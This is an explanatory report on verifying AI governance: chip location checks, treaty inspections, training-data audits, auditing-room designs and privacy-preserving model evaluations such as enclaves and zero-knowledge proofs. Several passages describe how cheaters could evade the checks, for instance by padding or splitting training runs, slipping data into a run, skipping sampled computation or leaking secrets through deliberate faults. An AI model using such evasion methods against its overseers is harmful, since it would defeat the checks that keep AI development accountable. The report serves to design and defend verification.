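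The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so it is harder to avoid by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

A determined customer could still divide its work among unconnected providers. Some members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower if a sensitive job could run on about ten clusters. That would lower it to about 76 H100s, which a university laboratory or a small company might rent. Providers would also have to compare payment details, login times and activity across accounts to find customers who were secretly working together.

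Checks on customers come closest to surveillance of ordinary users when the computing threshold that triggers them is low. Tang and Tran say that lower thresholds may require clearer rules about what information providers collect, how long they keep it, who can see it and how they can use it. Other members of the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would mostly affect very large clusters, since typical research needs far less computing. Both points are reasonable, but the second is true only while the threshold stays high.

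The US has clear authority over the export of a physical chip, so it can make checks on remote users a condition of the export licence. Its authority over someone abroad who rents a chip inside the US is less clear. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export controls to cloud computing. Nvidia has asked Congress to put the new remote-access rules into law.

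The checks also take up honest customers' time. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He accepts the need for safeguards but fears "vilifying an entire region".

### What the data could reveal

A timing check alone reveals little. Tang and Tran report that early versions locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which might show that the chip is in Japan but not whether it is in a university or a military base. Hoefer's warning that tracking could expose sensitive sites applies more strongly to inventories, which can list how many chips each building contains.

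A foreign government with those inventories could estimate how much AI computing power a rival has, where it is and how quickly it is growing. In a war, they could help that government choose targets. The US government could use the same information against friendly countries. For example, its trade negotiators might learn that an ally had little spare computing power and would struggle to refuse a bad deal on new chips.

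A rival cloud company that saw a competitor's telemetry could learn business details such as which regions the competitor was expanding into, how often its chips broke down and how many stood idle. It could then offer discounts to the competitor's customers when the competitor had new capacity sitting unused. Customer checks could reveal even more, because they identify who is renting the chips and sometimes what for.

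Besides the risk of hacking, Nvidia has a potential conflict of interest because it has invested in CoreWeave, an American neocloud. The new requirement covers neoclouds outside the US, so CoreWeave's foreign competitors must send data to a service that Nvidia runs. There is no sign that Nvidia has misused this data, but a neocloud in Malaysia, for example, would have good reason to want someone else to handle its location checks.

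### Who else could hold it?

One alternative is for the host country to keep the inventory of chips on its territory. In June 2025, Singapore's authorities took part in a US inspection of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. (Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.) If Singapore kept an inventory, it could answer specific questions from BIS without handing over the whole list. But a government that wants to attract data centres may not look very hard for violations.

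An independent organisation could run the landmark servers and verify the signatures. It would need to know each chip's identity and the country where the chip was allowed to be, but not how busy the chip was or who was renting it. Chipmakers could fund it through a fee on each export. Its records would attract spies, as any central database would, so it should delete the results of successful checks quickly.

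The owner has to know exactly where a chip is anyway, because the owner's technicians need to find the machine when it breaks. The owner could keep the detailed inventory and show it to inspectors only when a check fails.

| Information | Who should hold it | When BIS should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Country of each chip | Independent verifier | When a chip fails a check or stops answering |
| Exact site and inventory | The chip's owner | During an inspection, ideally with the host country |
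| Health and performance | The owner, and Nvidia if the owner wants its help | Never for a location check |
| Identity of large customers | The cloud company | When a licence requires it or there is evidence of evasion |
| Identity of small customers | The cloud company | Only through a specific legal request |

This arrangement would give BIS most of what it needs to find smuggled chips without giving it or Nvidia a constantly updated map of the world's data centres. It would work less well against a smuggler who had extracted a chip's key and could keep sending false replies that pass, so BIS would still need some random inspections.

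A failed check shouldn't lead straight to a penalty. A chip may stop responding because of a power cut or because its owner has sent it for repair. The owner should have a few days to explain before the verifier tells BIS, and longer before anyone suspends the owner's licence. A smuggler could use those days to move the chips, but a large cluster is difficult to dismantle quickly, and an owner who loses several hundred chips would still have to explain where they went.

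## How can rival states check each other's AI work without spying?

Knowing where a rival's chips are doesn't reveal whether the rival is keeping a promise about how to use them. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would want to inspect the other's data centres, but an inspector who saw enough to confirm compliance might also see model weights, military uses or a new training method. The openness that proves a state is complying may therefore make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the *transparency-security tradeoff* in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from the University of Oxford.

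Weapons inspectors have faced this problem for decades, with mixed results.

### Spies on the inspection teams in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked whether Iraq was giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few specialists of its own, so governments lent it experts and equipment.

Iraq repeatedly accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In January 1999, US officials anonymously admitted to American newspapers that intelligence agents had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Later press reports said that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had spied for anyone. He and the officials could both have been telling the truth, because an operator may not know that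 someone else is misusing its tools.

UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. The admissions gave Iraq a good argument for refusing. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a commission that employed its own staff, but weapons inspections didn't resume until November 2002. The spying was only one of several reasons for that gap of almost four years.

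An AI inspectorate that borrowed its engineers and monitoring software from the United States or China would be open to the same abuse.

### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the host more control over what inspectors see. A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask the treaty's agency for a *challenge inspection*. The host can't refuse, but it can use *managed access* to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The procedure is roughly as follows:

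1. The requesting state names the site and explains its suspicion. The agency's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
2. The inspectors agree with the host on a perimeter around the site. The host must let them inside it within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
3. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether substances listed in the treaty are present, or ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random.
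4. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. For example, it might admit one inspector to a room that is closed to the rest of the team.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how effective managed access would be in a serious dispute.

The procedure would need major changes for AI. A chemist can take a sample next to a covered machine and still find traces of nerve agent, but prohibited computing leaves no such residue. The delay of four and a half days would also be far too long. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* estimates that overwriting the working memory of a group of AI chips takes tens of minutes. Inspectors of AI therefore need a record that the host made before it knew what they would ask about.

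### What the inspector compares

Workload verification produces such a record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes three kinds, which differ in how much they reveal.

| Kind | What the tool records | What the inspector compares it with | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Signed counts of the work each chip did | The declared or permitted total | Whether a training run stayed under a limit |
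| Workload classification | How many chips worked together, how busy they were and how they communicated | Typical patterns of training and other work | Whether the chips were probably training a model |
| Detailed verification | Facts about the data, model or tests, established inside protected hardware | The rules in the agreement | Whether the developer used forbidden data or skipped a safety test |

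A cheater could add pointless calculations to disguise a training run, or split the run among several data centres so that each part looks small. More detailed records make this harder, but they also reveal more to a spy.

### Checking what a model learned from

An agreement might also forbid certain training data, such as instructions for hacking power stations. A developer asked to list its data could leave things out. The inspector could check the list by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all its AI developers combined.

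*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a cheaper method. The developer hands over a *training transcript* containing the data, the code and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. The inspector then makes three main checks.

The first check uses a *hash*, a short code computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the data. The developer has to hash the training data before training starts, and the hash determines the model's initial weights and the order in which the data is used. Changing a single character in the data would produce a completely different order, so it would be very hard for the developer to invent an innocent dataset afterwards that would have led to the same model.

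The second check relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text. The inspector calculates a memorisation score by taking the average loss on text that the developer kept out of training and subtracting the loss on a text from the transcript. If these losses were 3.0 and 2.7, the score would be 0.3. If the developer had never trained on the transcript text, the score would be close to zero. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

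Finally, the inspector repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints, choosing any that look suspicious and some others at random. If the result is too far from the developer's checkpoint, the transcript is probably false.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model. They secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one part of the training run. The memorisation check missed it because an inspector can't test for texts that aren't on the list. But the model's weights had changed by a suspicious amount between two checkpoints, and repeating that part of the training exposed the addition.

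The method can miss smaller additions, including ones that plant a hidden weakness in the model. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data in advance, which is a serious gap now that developers such as OpenAI do very large reinforcement learning runs. Reuel and colleagues mention that a verifier might instead infer from a model's answers whether it was trained on a particular text. This needs only black-box access, but proving that a developer did not use a whole dataset remains an open problem.

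For rival states, the biggest drawback is that the inspector receives the weights, data and code, which are what a spy would want. Choi and colleagues assume an inspector who can keep secrets. They suggest that later versions could run on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, with the inspector receiving only hashes.

### A design for states that trust nobody's chips

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a design meant to avoid that problem. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks specialists to find its faults. He assumes the worst case, in which each government works with all its companies, one country to cheat and the other to steal secrets.

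The rules in a treaty might require states to register models during training, approve them before anyone uses them, and prevent uses such as covert propaganda. Cankaya thinks that totals of computing power say too little about such rules, so the system has to be able to identify each individual piece of work. Here is how it would handle one question that a user sends to a chatbot:

1. The question enters a group of chips through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a simple device that copies traffic, turns both into hashes without interpreting them.
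2. The tap sends the hashes to the foreign inspector. A glass splitter in the outgoing cable gives the host an identical copy, so the host can check that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The host keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host must feed the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
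5. The room contains at least three separate computer systems: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks that the data match the hashes, runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answer, and looks for violations of the treaty.
6. If the three systems agree, the verdict goes to both sides. When there is no violation, it may consist only of the hashes that the inspector picked.

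The host can't replace an incriminating conversation after the inspector asks for it, because the replacement would have a different hash. The inspector never receives the conversation.

With three systems, the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build shared electronics for inspecting warheads, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. They did build devices that analyse a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. Cankaya's auditing room follows the same principle but must handle much more complicated evidence.

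### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction *p* of the work breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* random samples, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cankaya's figures, rounded here, assume that a check always recognises a violation.

| Samples checked | Chance of detection if 1% of the work is illegal | Chance if 0.1% is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
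| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so the system could be affordable even for very large ones. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the hardware it monitors costs.

Random checks are good at finding cheating that takes up a noticeable share of a state's computing, such as a large secret training run, but they are nearly useless against rare misuse. If one conversation in a billion helped someone design a nerve agent, checking 3,000 random conversations would have about a 3-in-a-million chance of finding one that did.

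A state that wants to hide its cheating has to evade inspectors every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state that has decided to leave the treaty and no longer cares who finds out.

### Errors, leaks and missing parts

A check can fail even if no one cheated. The host has failed if it can't produce the data or if the data don't match the hash. But if the model gives a different answer the second time, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating a dispute on the basis of ambiguous technical evidence. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

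The inspector could also use faults to spy. Suppose its computer is secretly programmed to search the data for the name of a submarine base and give a wrong verdict if it finds it. The three systems would then disagree and no verdict would leave the room, but the inspector would learn from the missing verdict that the name was there. Each deliberate fault can leak one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes a limit on how many faults the host must tolerate before it can demand an investigation.

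Engineers have built versions of several parts of this system, but the whole design is untested. Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps and power them securely. Training is harder to monitor than a chatbot because the chips exchange far more data. The tap must either handle that traffic or be placed around the whole cluster. Someone also has to guard the building and prevent the host from sending data out by radio or through the power lines.

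Even a perfect verification system would cover only the data centres where it was installed. Harack and colleagues propose using satellite images and intelligence work to find undeclared ones. So states would still spy on each other, though they might have less reason to do it through the inspectors.

### Does a police state gain anything new?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even the fear of leaks could speed up an AI race, since a developer that expects to lose its secrets may hurry to stay ahead. Companies therefore need to believe that the system monitoring them is secure, because even a leakproof design could do harm if they don't trust it.

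The paper argues that authoritarian states already have other surveillance tools, in reply to the worry that central monitoring would give governments too much power. Choi and colleagues make a similar argument about training data. They say such states can usually police their own developers already, and that a method requiring so much cooperation from the developer would add little to their powers.

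This argument underestimates what the new tools do. Police can seize a company's files today, but they can't easily tell whether the files are complete. Verification helps a treaty because it makes lying difficult, and it would help a censor for the same reason. China's pre-release test, for example, examines a chatbot's answers, so it could miss a model that a company had trained on banned accounts of Chinese history and then taught to avoid the subject. A verified training transcript could still reveal the banned texts.

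The need for cooperation also offers little protection when the state can compel it. The argument doesn't apply to countries whose governments don't yet have such powers. A democracy that builds a monitoring system for a treaty could later elect leaders who want to use it on their opponents.

Cankaya's design has a related problem, which comes from its flexibility. New software can search old records for violations that nobody had thought of earlier, which Cankaya counts as an advantage. But if two governments agreed to add "separatist propaganda" to the list of forbidden uses, the system would search users' conversations for it, and neither government would object. The safeguards protect states from each other but do much less for citizens whose own government is a party. The host would also have to keep a great deal of data that it might otherwise delete, and its police could demand that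 data.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips could reject any change to the monitoring unless several countries approve it. This would stop one government from extending the monitoring alone. A group of like-minded governments could still extend it together, so the safeguard would work better if at least one of those countries had independent courts and published every change it approved.

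### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families and estimate how well states could verify each.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
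| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The first three families resemble earlier agreements on sensitive technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, and Harack and colleagues consider them about as verifiable. The "political limits" mean that the state sending the knowledge or chips must find the risk of misuse tolerable. If one country gave another 5,000 chips for medical research, the sender could check that the chips were still in the right building, but it could never rule out that what the researchers learned there would eventually help their army.

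The last two families are harder because they depend on proving what a computer did. Weapons are the hardest case because an inspector who examined a drone's software might learn how to defeat it, and the owner could install different software as soon as the inspector left.

The study deliberately assumes difficult conditions, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. It still concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to the study, adding devices to networks could take as little as several months, while designing new chips would take years.

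That optimism is based on designs rather than a working system. Cankaya's paper isn't fully independent support for it, since one of the Oxford study's co-authors commented on the draft. The timetable also depends on governments wanting an agreement enough to fund the research.

### Who should run the checks?

Four kinds of operator are possible, and each could misuse the position differently.

| Operator | What it could misuse | Who would probably accept it |
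|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Its inspectors could spy for their own government | Two powers that get equal access to each other |
| Joint body of the rivals | Members could use it against third countries, or block an unwelcome finding | The rivals, if they have equal votes |
| International agency | Staff could pass secrets to their home countries | Smaller states, and large ones if they can limit access |
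| Neutral third country | It could trade secrets for favours, or give in to pressure from one side | Both rivals, if neither has much power over it |

*Direct inspection by each state* is the simplest arrangement. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear launchers under the New START treaty, and each had a reason to behave because the other could retaliate. Choi and colleagues compare their method to these inspections because it examines models a state has declared and can't discover hidden ones. Direct inspection suits two equally matched powers, but a smaller country without enough experts would have to let foreigners inspect its data centres and get little in return.

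A *joint body* would let both sides see the same evidence, which makes it harder for one of them to invent a violation. But the body could report only what both sides agreed on, so if its American members found evidence of Chinese cheating, its Chinese members could block the report by refusing to confirm it. Another risk is that both powers could benefit from sharing what they learned about a French or Indian company that rented chips in their data centres.

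An *international agency* has a stronger claim to represent countries that have no advanced AI but would suffer from an AI disaster. The weapons inspections in Iraq show what can go wrong if such an agency borrows its staff from governments. Permanent employees would be safer, though an engineer who expects to return to a job in her home country might still want to please its government.

A neutral third country could host the equipment. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals would build and guard together, and where neither could read the other's data. The host country wouldn't need to read any data either, but it could cut off the electricity or expel one side's guards. Cankaya would prefer to put an auditing room in every monitored data centre, so that confidential data never have to leave the site, even encrypted. That would mean many more rooms to protect,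 and a leak from any of them could be serious. A state would probably prefer its own building for military work and might accept a shared one for commercial chatbots.

The rivals could split the job among several operators. Each rival could supply its own taps and computer for the auditing room, and a neutral country could supply the third computer, so that no country could produce a verdict alone. An international agency could investigate the mismatches that can't be explained automatically, which would require people to enter the building and make judgements.

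Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject individual inspectors when the agency proposes them, but it can't remove anyone from a team after learning that an inspection is coming. The same rule for AI would let China keep out a former CIA officer without letting it turn away the engineer most likely to find a problem.

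## Can a tool be built to reveal only what its operator is entitled to know?

Cankaya's auditing room is an elaborate way to give an inspector a verdict without the evidence behind it. Domestic overseers could use something similar, since a regulator may need to know whether a chatbot passed a safety test but doesn't need the chatbot's weights.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim *structured transparency*. A system achieves it to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when, and how they can use it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without anyone seeing its contents.

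Most information is hard to separate from other information. A driver's licence shows a doorman the customer's name and address as well as her age, and once he has a copy, little except the law stops him from using it for something else. An independent overseer could look at everything and pass on only the relevant part, but someone would then have to check that the overseer doesn't misuse its access.

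The framework has five components. Suppose an audit checks whether a model passed a fixed test, which requires refusing at least 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests.

- *Input privacy* means that the evaluator doesn't see the weights and the developer doesn't see the questions.
- *Output privacy* means that nobody can work out the weights or the questions from the result.
- *Input verification* means that the evaluator can confirm that the developer supplied the right model.
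- *Output verification* means that both sides can confirm that the test ran correctly.
- *Flow governance* means that nobody can change the test, or who receives the result, without the agreement of everyone entitled to a say.

### Committing to a model

A cryptographic *commitment* lets a developer commit to a model's weights without revealing them. The developer publishes a short code computed from the weights, much like the hashes in Cankaya's design, and can't later find different weights that match it.

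A commitment lets other techniques check that the developer didn't send the evaluator a safer model than the one it sells. It doesn't show by itself whether the model passed the test.

In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that uses commitments to prove which model wrote a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it took about 39 minutes to commit to Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. That commitment covers about 16 million requests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its method took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, committing to Maverick would take 14 to 16 hours.

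A developer can also commit to the record of a computation and let a verifier inspect small parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that this kind of commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. But each inspection reveals some of the weights, and the method is faster partly because it keeps less information secret.

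### Running the test in a protected area

Confidential computing can keep both the weights and the questions secret. The test runs in the hardware-protected area, called an *enclave*:

1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. The developer or the evaluator starts an enclave on a rented machine. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
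3. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to run.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

If the agreed result is a pass or a fail, the evaluator learns only that about the model, and the developer learns nothing about the individual questions.

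The signed hash is useful only if both sides know what the software does. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its published source code and get the same hash. If even one honest person gets a different hash, the two sides know something is wrong.

Some of the developer's code may be secret too. The developer can black out those parts if a program confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

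### A real test of Gemini

Google DeepMind tried this with one of its own models, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), written by staff from Google and its partners, gives the technical details.

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The questions came from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, and nobody had ever put them to a model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

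The enclave ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the process and ran code only after both sides had approved it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. AVERI's own staff graded the answers, so they learned more about the model than whether it passed.

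The main achievement was that organisations trusted an enclave with real secrets. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data as stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial took 28 minutes, of which moving data and computing took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

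The paper on the Gemini pilot doesn't include any test scores. According to the paper, the pilot also fell short of its design. AVERI couldn't inspect all the software because rewriting Google's proprietary code was too much work. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement, but it was relying partly on Google to keep the company from seeing AVERI's questions.

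That may be acceptable for a first trial, but it would be a poor way to protect a classified weapons test. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a UK government listing of an earlier OpenMined project, says that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The Gemini pilot supports only the weaker claim that these barriers are much lower for a model that fits on one chip. The largest models would need clusters of enclaves, where the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets.

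### Proving an answer without showing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip. The developer runs the test and provides each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

The developer has to see the questions, though, so this method suits a public test or one the evaluator is willing to use only once. In principle, the developer could also hide the answers and prove only that the model passed, but would then have to prove that the grading was correct too.

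FlashProve can process about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one H100 GPU. If each of the 1,000 questions and its answer together filled the maximum of 1,024 tokens, generating the proofs would take about 2.6 hours, and checking them on an ordinary 24-thread processor would take about 4.7 hours. An auditor could afford that, but proving every reply to every customer would be far too expensive because it takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

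A cheaper system, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), works for models whose weights are already public. It generated proofs for replies from a 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, or $64 for 1,000 requests of that length. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and someone who collected about 20,000 of them could recover weights that were secret.

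FlashProve and Sable also prove something slightly different from what an auditor wants to know. Chatbots normally use decimal arithmetic, and its rounding can vary with how the computer groups the work. To avoid that variation, both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's first choices, and none matched at every word. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the next token 86% of the time.

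These differences may have little effect on an overall score. For two related models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But a model that narrowly passes a test in one version could fail it in the other.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead, with some tolerance for rounding. This method applies to the model customers actually use, but under the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass.

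### Splitting the computation among several parties

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several computers work on data that none of them can read. To hide the number 7, for example, one computer could receive 52 and another −45. The two numbers add up to 7, but neither computer can work that out from its own number. In the audit, the developer would split its weights this way and the evaluator would split its questions. The computers would then run the test on the pieces and reassemble only the result. The secrets are safe as long as the computers' owners don't combine their pieces.

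The computers can add hidden numbers separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), one system needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and most tests use far smaller models. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take almost a year. The system also assumed that everyone would follow the protocol, which rivals may not do.

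Smaller models are faster but still need a lot of data. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers processed 128 tokens with BERT-large, a language model from 2018, in about three seconds, but they had to exchange 2.4 GB of data and use 37 GB of keys. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that the delay also grows when more parties take part, even with very small models.

For now, multi-party computation is more practical for simple sums. Five developers could use it to learn their total number of serious incidents without any of them revealing its own number.

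| Technique | What the evaluator learns | Does the developer see the questions? | Largest model reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | Nothing about the score | No | 400 billion parameters | 39 minutes, once |
| Confidential computing | The agreed result | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not stated | Under 5% extra computing, by a 2023 Nvidia estimate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answers, and that the committed model wrote them | Yes | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time |
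| Multi-party computation | The agreed result | No | 7 billion parameters | About five minutes per token |

An evaluator with a secret test should therefore probably run it in an enclave and use zero-knowledge proofs on a sample of public questions to check that customers get the model it tested.

### Three keys out of five

None of these techniques controls who may start an audit. One way to do that is to split the tool's key among five people so that any three can use it together, but fewer can't. A bank safe-deposit box that needs two keys works similarly.

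Suppose someone who wants to misuse the tool has a 0.1 probability of coercing each key-holder, and that these probabilities are independent. If one person held the whole key, misuse would succeed with probability 0.1. With five holders, it succeeds only if at least three give in:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is about 0.0086, so shared control makes misuse almost 12 times less likely.

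This protection depends on the holders being independent. If all five live under one government that can coerce them together, the probability of misuse is the probability that the government does so. If that is 0.1, splitting the key has not reduced the risk. A government that already controls two holders needs only one of the other three, and its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, which is higher than the 0.1 risk of trusting one independent person with the whole key.

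Key-holders can also block legitimate use. A regulator might urgently need to test a model that seems to help people make nerve agents. If the developer and two of its business partners hold three of the five keys, they can stop the test by doing nothing. Requiring more keys makes misuse harder but blocking easier. The figures below assume that each holder also has an independent 0.1 probability of refusing a legitimate request.

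| Keys required | Probability that misuse succeeds | Probability that a legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring three of five keys is sensible if misusing the tool and blocking its use would be about equally harmful. A tool that can search users' conversations should need more keys than one that reports only whether a model passed a test. The Gemini pilot required approval from both sides, so either side could have stopped it.

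### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to a server. An attacker who tampered with the memory hardware could read protected data or recover the keys that sign attestations, then use such a key to pass off an ordinary computer as a secure enclave.

According to the paper on the Gemini pilot, a cloud provider couldn't recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. The 2025 attacks suggest this claim needs qualifying. They are most worrying when the audited company owns the machine, as Google did, because it then has unrestricted physical access. A data centre that neither side owns, with guards or cameras that both sides trust, would be safer.

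Enclaves also depend on the chip maker, which certifies the keys and writes low-level software that outsiders can't inspect or rebuild. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure if the chip maker and the cloud provider are unlikely to work together against the user. That assumption is usually reasonable for a company protecting a benchmark, but less so for a foreign government, because the US government might be able to pressure both Nvidia and an American cloud provider.

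### Learning secrets from permitted answers

An operator can sometimes discover a secret by asking several harmless-looking questions. For example, a tool might search a chatbot's logs but report only totals. An official asks how many users in a town sought advice about leaving a religious sect, and the answer is 41. He then asks the same question but excludes users who joined on 3 May, and the answer is 40. If he knows that a particular woman was the only user who joined that day, he has learned that she sought this advice.

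*Differential privacy* puts a formal limit on how much a tool's answers can leak by adding a small random error to each one. Each question uses up some of that protection, so the tool must also limit the number of questions. The error hardly matters in a count of thousands of users, but it could be serious in a count of a handful of dangerous incidents.

A single pass-or-fail result reveals very little about a model with billions of parameters. Thousands of carefully chosen tests could reveal more, such as whether the developer had trained the model on a particular document. Song points out that if a developer sometimes can't produce a proof, those failures can also leak information, because their pattern depends on the model's hidden workings. An observer can learn from that pattern after enough requests.

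### When the permitted question is abusive

People can use even a perfectly secure tool to ask a question that nobody should ask. A government could use an enclave to test whether a chatbot refuses to criticise the president, and receive only a pass or a fail. It would learn no trade secrets and read nobody's conversations, but it could still ban every model that failed. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues accept that their tools are "morally agnostic" and that a system can be ideal for its designers but harmful to its users.

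Secrecy can make this abuse harder to detect. In the Gemini pilot, the questions were hidden from Google so that it could not train its model on them. Hiding the questions would also prevent a developer from noticing that a supposed safety test was mostly about politics. Someone independent of both sides should therefore read the questions before the test, and the evaluator should publish them once it no longer needs them.

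### What design can prevent

| Misuse | Can design prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An evaluator copies the weights | Mostly, with an enclave or zero-knowledge proofs |
| A developer trains its model on the test | Mostly, with an enclave |
| A developer sells a different model from the one it submitted | Partly, with a commitment and proofs for a sample of replies |
| One rogue official runs a forbidden search | Mostly, with several independent key-holders |
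| An official delays a result to put pressure on a company | No |
| A government coerces all the key-holders | No |
| A lawful operator changes the question | No, but design can reveal the change |

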